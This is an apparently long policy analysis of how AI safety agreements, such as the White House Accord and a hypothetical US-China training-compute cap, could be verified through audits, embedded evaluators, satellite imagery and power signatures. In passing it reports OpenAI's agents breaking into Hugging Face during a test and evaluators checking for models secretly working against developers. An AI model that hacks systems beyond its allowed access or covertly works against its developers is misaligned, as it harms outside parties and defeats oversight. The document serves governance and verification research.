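> 4. This Agreement, including its annexes and any inspection arrangements made under it, shall enter into force 30 days after the Parties have exchanged instruments of ratification if, for each Party, either:
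>    (a) its assessor has given a favourable report within the twelve months before the exchange; or
>    (b) its approving body has voted to proceed without a favourable report and has published its reasons.
>
> 5. If an assessor has not reported within twelve months of signature, its Party's approving body may proceed under paragraph 4(b).

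## Applying the requirement to agreements with AI companies

Agreements with companies have no ratification stage. A contract usually binds a company as soon as both sides sign, so any pre-entry assessment has to come first. If the assessment is unfavourable, officials can decline to sign. US law already requires something close to this for foreign investment.

### The test for foreign investment agreements

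The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. If it finds a risk, it can let the purchase go ahead under a mitigation agreement. For example, a foreign fund buying part of a data-centre operator might promise to keep its own staff out of the server rooms.

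Under section 4565 of Title 50 of the US Code, the committee may enter into such an agreement only if it determines that the agreement resolves the security concern. In deciding this, it must consider whether the terms are "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way" and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement.

Officials tend to describe this as three separate requirements. CFIUS tells companies on its website that it uses its power only after determining that the measures meet all three. A former CFIUS negotiator also describes them as separate requirements in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. But the statute makes them factors in a single judgement, so the committee could in theory accept weak verification if it thought the agreement resolved the concern anyway. A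 legislator who copied the text for AI should require a separate finding on verifiability.

The "reasonably calculated" standard requires a prediction, since nobody has yet complied or cheated. According to a law firm's account, *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*, officials ask how the obligations would work in the "real world" and whether the terms account for the parties' incentives. They also treat trust in the parties as a foundation. The arms control statute, by contrast, requires officials to assume concealment.

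The best-known refusal involved TikTok. In 2022 its Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered a long agreement under which the American company Oracle would inspect the app's software. The government judged that it could not check ByteDance's promises and declined to sign. It later told the courts that it lacked the resources to monitor compliance. The software had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review. TikTok complained that officials had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong.

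The committee that makes the finding is not independent, because a lead agency negotiates the agreement and then monitors and enforces it. This arrangement has one advantage over the State Department assessing its own treaty, since an agency that exaggerates what it can monitor will have to do the monitoring itself. If the committee's members cannot agree on how to handle a risky deal, those who favour another course must also justify it in writing. A version for AI companies could keep both features and still have an office outside the negotiations make the finding on verifiability.

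For each agreement, the committee must also write a monitoring plan. The plan must name the responsible agency and explain how it will monitor compliance, how often it will review compliance, whether an outside body will help, and what will happen if the company does not cooperate. However, the statute requires a plan only for an agreement that the committee has entered into, and does not require the committee to write the plan before entering into the agreement. For AI agreements, the plan should come first, because nobody can judge whether a promise can be checked without knowing how someone would check it.

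Outside monitors do some of this work. The committee values their technical expertise, which its own agencies may lack, and their ability to start quickly. The company usually hires and pays the monitor, subject to the agencies' approval. To limit the conflict of interest, the statute requires the committee to ensure that the monitor owes the company no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put a client's interests first). The monitor can therefore report a breach without violating such a duty, but it may still want to please the company in order to be hired again.

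A legal test does not guarantee good monitoring afterwards. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2024 that the committee had no documented process for deciding on enforcement across its member agencies, and that this had made it harder to respond to some violations. The Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff, but had based the number on an estimate rather than an assessment of its needs.

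### What a government could withhold

The buyer needs CFIUS's approval, so CFIUS can refuse an agreement without letting the purchase go ahead. It can suspend a pending purchase, and the president can block one. An American AI company generally needs no federal approval to train a model, so if officials refuse to sign a weak safety agreement, the company carries on without any agreement.

The government would therefore have to attach the agreement to something the company wants, such as federal land for a data centre, an export licence, a defence contract or protection from certain lawsuits. Congress could give the government much more leverage by requiring a licence for the largest training runs.

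Suppose the United States prepares for the agreement in the training-cap example by leasing land to a company for a data centre with 300,000 chips, and in return the company promises to keep every training run below 10^27 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips would reach the limit in a little over three months. Before signing, the lead agency would have to explain how it would notice a run continuing into a fourth month and how it would know about chips the company rents elsewhere. If the company would not open its rental records, the agency could refuse the lease, or it could accept a promise about that one building as long as it did not describe the result as a cap on the company.

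### The White House Accord under the same test

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leading figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that sets out four layers of controls. The former CFIUS negotiator applied the committee's test to it and objected to the statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has violated a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

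That reading is slightly too harsh. The accord ends by declaring that the companies "are committed to doing this", according to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, which quotes the text at length. That wording is closer to a promise, but the layers are also hard to check.

In the first layer, each company is to have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An auditor could confirm that controls exist, but the accord does not define "robust". Some vagueness may be deliberate. *Common Causes of CFIUS Agreement Non-Compliance and Enforcement Risk*, by the consultancy Ankura, notes that CFIUS agreements also use loose terms such as "industry standard", which let a company choose a recognised standard that suits its business, whereas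 the accord does not tie "robust" to any standard.

The first layer also contains the accord's most testable wording. It says the controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", so one serious incident would show that the controls had failed. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. But outsiders may never learn of a smaller incident unless the company tells them, and only the company knows what it intended.

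The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. Anyone with access to the company's records could confirm that the team exists. It is harder to judge whether the company has "empowered" it, though an auditor could ask whether the team is allowed to stop a training run and whether it ever has.

The third layer is an independent auditor or evaluator, who must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means comparing them with the company's own intentions. A company that planned to check for biological risks once a year would pass if it did so. Business Standard notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method. One company could hire accountants to confirm that staff follow the procedures while another hires researchers to try to defeat those procedures, and both could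 say they had complied.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they reveal. It is easy to verify that the committee exists. But under the text, the auditors' findings go to directors of the audited company, who face no penalty for ignoring them.

An assessor could therefore check whether the companies had set up the right teams and committees, but not whether these were good enough to prevent harm. Under the CFIUS test, officials should have sent the draft back.

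### Whether a voluntary text can lead to law

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling the accord "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had committed to internal controls and several layers of audit. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Its defenders can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to audit an AI company well, and that a strict law passed now might entrench the wrong method. Voluntary audits would let companies and evaluators make their mistakes before Congress makes audits a legal requirement. A public commitment also gives critics, customers and perhaps consumer-protection lawyers something to hold a company to.

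Recent history gives this argument some support. Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and three months later he signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. The voluntary commitments did precede a binding rule, but the rule did not outlast Biden's presidency, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, there is less reason to leave the accord in its present form for long.

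The accord will be useful as a first step only if the early audits show what auditors need. Two of the signatories have published some of their evaluators' terms before the December deadline.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators had often seen only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a commercial interest in recommending embedded evaluators because it wants to do this work, but its point about timing holds regardless.

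Anthropic was the first AI company to give an outside evaluator "employee-like access". It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

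OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will look for signs that models are secretly working against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

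This is much less than Altman promised. Transluce's staff will have access for six weeks from early December, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the accord while falling short of Altman's pledge. This is possible because the accord does not guarantee an auditor any particular access.

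### Who pays, who chooses and who reads the report

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic believes evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. These are good rules for a pilot, but unpaid evaluators need donors, who may not want to finance an audit of every large developer every year. A law could make the companies fund audits without paying the auditors directly. The CFIUS statute already allows the committee to collect filing fees into a Treasury fund, and an AI agency could use a similar fund to pay auditors.

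An auditor can also hope to do business with the company it audits. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. The work may well make models safer, but a government should hesitate to count it as an independent audit.

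Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable, since these people will see secrets that a foreign government would like to steal. But a company could also use it to keep out a capable critic. Under a binding agreement, a government office could do the vetting and let the company object on stated grounds.

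The two companies differ most over access to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation.

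An employee who suspects a breach is unlikely to report it through the company that might be responsible. CFIUS expects the security officers that companies appoint under its agreements to be available to meet government agencies without other company representatives present. An AI agreement should give auditors the right to meet any employee on the same terms.

Limits on time and scope can also weaken an independent assessment. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators got six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's new assessment would be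 narrower than METR had proposed.

The agreements also differ in what the evaluator can publish. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because Apollo argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the published terms do not guarantee a copy to any government agency.

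Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions limit its conclusions. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A list of refusals may be the most useful result of these pilots for legislators, because it would show what access a law needs to guarantee.

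Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank cannot remove, METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. A government that relied on METR's work to verify an agreement would need a right of access that Anthropic could not withdraw after an embarrassing report.

### State laws that begin after a delay

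State legislators have begun to write audits into law. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which gives developers time to organise their records and auditors time to hire and train staff. But the requirement will take effect whether or not auditors are ready. To assess, before the audits begin, whether compliance can be verified, the state would need a named official to report during 2027 on which duties an auditor could check, and with what access.

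California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, comes closer. It would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, after reviewing each organisation's plan for auditing models and its independence from the industry. An official would thus have to judge the auditor's methods before its certificates counted. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would encourage them to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

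AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors for misconduct. The register would help the public find out who the auditors are, but it would not establish that a registered auditor could detect a breach.

A state could fill the gap with trial audits at two or three developers in the year before the duty begins, using only the access that the law will guarantee. The agency in charge would publish the results, and the legislature could redraft or postpone any duty that competent auditors could not check. Developers might obstruct the trial to win a postponement, so a failure caused by a developer's refusal should not delay any duty. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment of OpenAI soon afterwards. This work could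 give Illinois legislators evidence about access well before the first audits in 2028.

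## Turning a commitment into claims that can be checked

The White House Accord requires a company's controls to be "robust", which an auditor cannot measure, and a treaty can contain promises that are just as hard to check. The assessor's first technical step is therefore to rewrite each promise as a claim that evidence could show to be false. Such a claim specifies an object, a quantity, a place and a time. "China will limit dangerous AI training" lacks almost all of these, so the assessor could rewrite it as "Nobody in China trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP in 2027". An analyst can then work out what evidence would contradict it.

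Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere have begun to work on this step together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how to turn goals for governing AI into "concrete, checkable claims". It groups the ways of checking these claims into three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers accept that some are much less mature than others. Their agreement does not commit either government, but negotiators could borrow their wording.

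In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start with a goal, turn it into a rule, and then look for a measurable property of models, data or code. For example, the goal might be to halt work on a model that poses unmanageable risks. If the developer carried on in secret, the evidence would be a new model with higher performance and a suspicious training history. They also warn that a rule can be easy to verify and still miss its purpose. Proof that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations does not show that the resulting model is safe.

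### Four promises and the traces they leave

In the training-cap example, "no training run above 10^27 FLOP" needs more careful wording. A developer could stop at 9 × 10^26, save the model and begin a "new" run from the saved copy, so the claim should count every operation used to train a model, including those used to train any earlier model it was built from. Many chips can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the text has to specify whether both kinds count equally. The claim also can't cover only chips "in China" or "in the United States", because companies rent chips abroad. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres for this reason, The Straits Times reported. A better claim would be that, since the treaty took effect, nobody under a party's jurisdiction has raised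 the total training compute of any model above 10^27 FLOP, on chips anywhere.

A breach of this claim would show clearly in the chips' power use and heat, but answering customers' questions would look the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

A chip declaration is easier to check because chips are physical objects. A party might claim that, on the first day of each quarter, its list includes every site where it keeps more than a stated number of AI chips, with the count at each. Inspectors can visit a listed site and count the chips. The parties must still define an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) borrows criteria from US export controls, which consider a chip's total performance,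 its performance relative to its size and whether the maker markets it for data centres. US officials had to revise their first version of those criteria, so a treaty would need a way to update its own.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. A government could verify the declaration fairly well but the cap badly, even at the same building, because the declaration mostly concerns the chips' location and the cap concerns their use. But counting chips at the listed sites cannot show that the list is complete.

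A rule on testing before release depends on two events happening in the right order. The claim to check might be that no one outside the developer uses a model above a stated size until an agreed laboratory has recorded the model's results on agreed tests. A public release is easy to see and date. The test leaves a record, but an inspector must also establish that the released model is the one that was tested. Dong's essay *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove such facts to outsiders without exposing the model.

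A claim about the "release" of a model does not cover private use. As Baker and colleagues note, examining public products would miss a model that its owner uses privately, for example in a large disinformation campaign or for unsafe research. The parties could widen the claim to cover internal use, but that use would leave no public trace, so verification would depend on records inside the company.

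Outsiders would see almost no evidence of whether a country was keeping the promise Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans take part in military decisions. In one of his versions, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nobody has defined "major" or "involved", so there is no quantity to check. Suppose the parties fixed this by requiring an officer to approve every missile launch. A satellite could detect the launch, but the missile would look the same whether the officer spent an hour on the decision, approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds or never saw it. The evidence would be in command logs, which the military could alter and would be very reluctant to show a rival. Technicians could also change the software after an inspector left.

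Nuclear inspectors have been able to rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which was hard to distinguish from the SS-20 when in its canister. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to show that AI verification lacks a measurement that trained experts on both sides can check against an objective standard. Counting compute would not help much, because a small model may be enough for a narrow military task.

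Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. An assessor should therefore report that the broad military promise cannot be verified, and suggest narrower claims that could be checked. For example, each side could publish an order requiring an officer to authorise any nuclear launch, and show the other that its launch equipment needs a physical key. Inspectors could check the order and the key, though neither would prove what happens in a war.

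### Four ways to break the cap

Even a well-worded cap is too broad for one inspector to verify with one method. A violator could report a training run falsely, or report it accurately and hope that nobody notices it is over the limit. It could also run the training secretly at a declared facility, or build a data centre that it never declares. Baker and colleagues match each of these routes with a claim to verify:

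- The declared runs happened as described.
- The declared runs comply with the rules.
- Declared facilities have no large undeclared uses.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

If all four claims are true, no large violation is possible. But a rational violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false report but agencies have only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the overall chance of detecting a violation is about 30 per cent. An assessor who averaged the two figures would report 60 per cent and badly mislead the ministers.

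A violator could also combine routes by doing half of a run on hidden chips and half on misreported ones, so that neither half would break the cap by itself. To account for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the threshold for the whole agreement, for example at half. In the training-cap example, the threshold for each check would then be 5 × 10^26 FLOP of unexplained compute.

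### How large a breach, and how much warning

No verification system can catch every breach, so the assessor needs to know which ones matter. A significant violation is a breach large enough to defeat the agreement's purpose if nobody detects it in time. Detection is in time if governments can respond within the warning time, which is the interval between detection and the violator getting what it wants.

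Nuclear inspectors have used similar ideas for decades. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims for "timely detection", and its deadline for detecting a loss has traditionally depended on how long the material would take to turn into a weapon. It has aimed to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

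Critics have long argued that the IAEA's quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a modern design could use less. The IAEA's figure allows for material lost during manufacturing, which is reasonable for a first bomb but less so for an experienced state. People would dispute an AI treaty's threshold in the same way, so the assessor should publish the reasoning behind it.

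In the training-cap example, any concealed run that passes 10^27 FLOP is a significant violation. A company that overshoots by 1 per cent at a declared facility and reports it has broken the treaty's terms, but has hardly threatened its purpose. The equivalent of the time needed to turn plutonium into a bomb is the time needed to train the model:

training time = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

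Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. If, as assumed earlier, each chip has a maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and utilisation is 40 per cent, 100,000 chips take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Hiding a data centre breaks the duty to declare as soon as the site qualifies as large, but the training run doesn't break the cap until it passes 10^27 FLOP. The duty to declare therefore gives early warning. If an agency finds the 100,000-chip site on day 150, the other government still has 139 days to act before the violator has a model above the cap. Without that duty, the site would be lawful until day 289, and by then it would be too late to keep the run below the cap.

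An agency must find the site early enough to give governments time to respond. Suppose they need 90 days to confirm the evidence, confront the other side and act. The number is invented, but an assessor would have to choose one.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Latest detection that leaves 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,894 days (nearly 8 years) | Day 2,804 |
| 30,000 | 965 days | Day 875 |
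| 100,000 | 289 days | Day 199 |
| 300,000 | 96 days | Day 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | Before training starts |

On these figures, finding a cluster of 10,000 chips is not urgent. A cluster of 300,000 or more leaves so little time that an agency would have to find it during construction, when its size at least makes it conspicuous. The most demanding case for detection after training begins is the 100,000-chip cluster, which the agencies must be able to find within about 200 days.

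The times in the table depend on chip utilisation and speed. At 30 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would take 386 days, and at 50 per cent they would take 231. Chips twice as fast would halve all the times. The treaty should therefore define a large data centre by its total computing capacity instead of its number of chips. The 100,000 chips in the example have a capacity of 10^20 FLOP per second, and a site with 50,000 chips of twice the speed would have the same capacity.

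Scher and Thiergart propose a much tougher standard. They think verification and enforcement should aim to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A violator that would otherwise use 100,000 chips must then be unable to hide more than about 1,000, which would take 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. They accept that weaker checks could still be useful, particularly in combination.

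### What better algorithms do to the cap

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as researchers find more efficient methods, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is today. If the compute needed falls threefold in a year, a developer can match a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train with about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. On 100,000 chips, the training time drops from 289 days to about 96. Since the response takes 90 of those days, the agencies have about six days to find the site instead of 199.

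Whether this matters depends on why the parties agreed to the cap. If they only want to stop each other from getting ahead, a training method that both sides know about changes little, because a cheating party would still have to exceed 10^27 FLOP to beat a compliant rival. A secret method, however, could put one side ahead without exceeding the cap. If the aim is to keep anyone from building a model above a certain level of ability, better methods make the cap ineffective even when nobody cheats. After a year, a company could openly train a model with 10^27 FLOP and get the performance that would have taken 3 × 10^27 when the treaty was signed. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10^26, which a hidden cluster could pass in 96 days.

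Estimates of the rate of progress vary a lot. Scher and Thiergart use about threefold a year, based on 2024 research by Ho and colleagues, while Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to an annual gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After one year, gains in that range would cut the training time with 100,000 chips to between 160 and 55 days. If training took 55 days, even detecting it on the first day would leave less than 90 days to respond.

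These estimates are old for such a fast-moving field, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress could speed up if AI systems automate AI research. An assessor should commission a new estimate and give its verdict for both ends of the range. Hardware is also getting cheaper, so a given sum buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, a violator with a fixed budget could get almost four times as much from its money after a year.

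Even Scher and Thiergart's standard would not stay adequate for long. After four years of threefold annual gains, 1,000 hidden chips could do in about a year what would have taken them 79 years at the start. Baker and colleagues conclude that preventing violations at a fixed level of compute or capability is probably not viable indefinitely. They think governments should use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that they can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments that need more time could limit chip manufacturing or expensive experiments on algorithms, though with serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues include limits on research in their draft agreement.

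### Gains that come after training

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model further by training it on more examples or rewarding good answers. A cap would include this post-training if it counted every operation that went into the model, rather than only those in pre-training. But even that wider cap would miss some of the gains. If a post-training method that used little compute improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training would, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could match one at a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

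Other gains come during inference, when people use the model. A developer can let a model work for longer on each question, or run thousands of copies on the same problem. Neither adds to the model's training compute, so a party could obey the cap while the abilities the cap was meant to limit kept growing. Limiting inference would require inspectors to monitor far more hardware, because small models already run on laptops. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a few highly secure data centres and monitoring those. This works only if nobody has published or stolen the weights.

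Some proposals depend on telling training and inference apart. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from amodo, gives the example of a claim that certain chips do only inference. This is a good narrow claim for a data centre that serves customers, but in modern post-training a model generates huge numbers of trial answers before its developer uses the best ones to improve it. Generating those answers is inference, so the chips could contribute to training without breaking the claim. The claim should therefore forbid any use of the answers to train a model, including on chips elsewhere. Inspectors would then need to know where the answers went as well as what the chips did.

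### Many small sites

A violator could spread its 100,000 hidden chips over many buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run split among 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. If this made the run 30 per cent more expensive, they think a determined state would pay. If it instead made the run 30 per cent longer, the run would last 376 days rather than 289. The other side would then have more warning, but it would be looking for much smaller buildings. Google has already trained one of its largest models across several data centres, though over its own fast network and with no need to hide. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that training will lose very little efficiency when spread over many sites.

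The wording of the declaration matters because all 20 sites would be legal if the parties had to declare only buildings with more than 50,000 chips. Baker and colleagues avoid this by treating all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, even if they are in many places. The training-cap treaty should do the same, and should also set the declaration threshold for individual sites well below 5,000 chips. The drawback of a low threshold is that inspectors would have to visit many ordinary businesses and perhaps sensitive government computers.

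The assessor can now give the intelligence agencies a precise target. Under the model clause, a favourable report can be up to twelve months old when ratification is complete, so the target should allow for a year of progress. After that year's threefold gain, 30,000 chips would take about 322 days to match what 10^27 FLOP could do at signature. The agencies should therefore be able to find 30,000 hidden chips, spread over six sites of 5,000, within about 230 days of the start of training. They should also state their chance of success, since ministers may need 60 or 90 per cent depending on how far they trust the other side. A year later, the same calculation would give 10,000 chips at two sites.

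## Detecting undeclared data centres and training from outside

Inspectors can visit only known sites, so finding a hidden data centre depends on sources of information that don't need the other state's consent. In the training-cap example, these sources have to reveal 30,000 chips, split evenly across six sites, within about 230 days of the start of training. Most of these sources are much better for finding a large building than for showing what happens inside it.

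Researchers usually measure such sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the speed assumed in the example, so the two counts are roughly comparable.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI, a research institute, maps large data centres using satellite images, permits and company documents. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, free low-resolution images are taken often enough to date when land is cleared and roofs are completed. In sharper images, analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each to estimate how much power the computers can draw. In *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, Epoch AI expects one building at a site in Inner Mongolia to be running by the end of 2026, because it had all its chillers and lacked only a roof. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI infers that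 a building in Virginia is already operating, because moving cooling fans leave coloured traces in the image.

Building a data centre on open land gives months of warning before anyone can train a model there, but converting an existing building gives less. xAI put its Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis and had 100,000 chips running after 122 days. Satellite images can also expose false statements about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of Colossus and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with official timelines and company announcements, and found inconsistencies.

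*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size below which each detection method stops working. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A cooling tower would make it stand out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

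The 10 MW limit rests mainly on a single image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. In its test, it found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Each site in the training-cap example would draw 5 to 7.5 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites of that size. The test also assumed that nobody was hiding the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals them. They expect 100,000 chips to be difficult to hide.

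Aircraft could take sharper pictures, but China can keep them out of its airspace. Infrared images are more promising, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared especially useful for finding concealed sites because heat is hard to mask, though they describe ways a determined builder might disperse it. Infrared gives less warning than pictures of construction because the machines produce heat only once they are running.

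### The power signature

Colossus drew about 300 MW when it had 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 150 MW and each site of 5,000 needs 7.5 MW. Other data centres use quite different amounts of power for the same computing. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's pages on the Inner Mongolian and Virginian sites and from its *Google Omaha*, which also projects that site's growth.

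| Site | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | Power per equivalent | What 150 MW would run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chester, Virginia | 82 MW | 88,000 | 0.93 kW | 161,000 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 kW | 126,000 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.80 kW | 83,000 |
| Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.44 kW | 343,000 |

An analyst who knew a site's exact power use but not its chip type could therefore be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of two. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 150 MW site would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 350 days at the Ulanqab ratio and in 180 days at the Chester ratio. As chips become more efficient, a hidden site of a given capacity will also need less power and cooling.

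A load of 150 MW is large for one building but not for heavy industry. An aluminium smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws roughly 480 MW continuously, and Koopmanschap and Barten report American cryptocurrency mines of up to 500 MW. China uses about 1,100 GW on average, more than 7,000 times as much as the hypothetical site, so nobody would notice the site in national statistics. The 7.5 MW sites would be even harder to find.

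Local electricity records are more useful. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat demand, so an agency would need to compare the load with what the building appears to be. A warehouse that used 7.5 MW all night would deserve attention. But the other state's utilities hold the records, and without their cooperation an agency would have to obtain them by espionage. The load also appears only once the computers start running, although a new substation or power line may reveal the site earlier.

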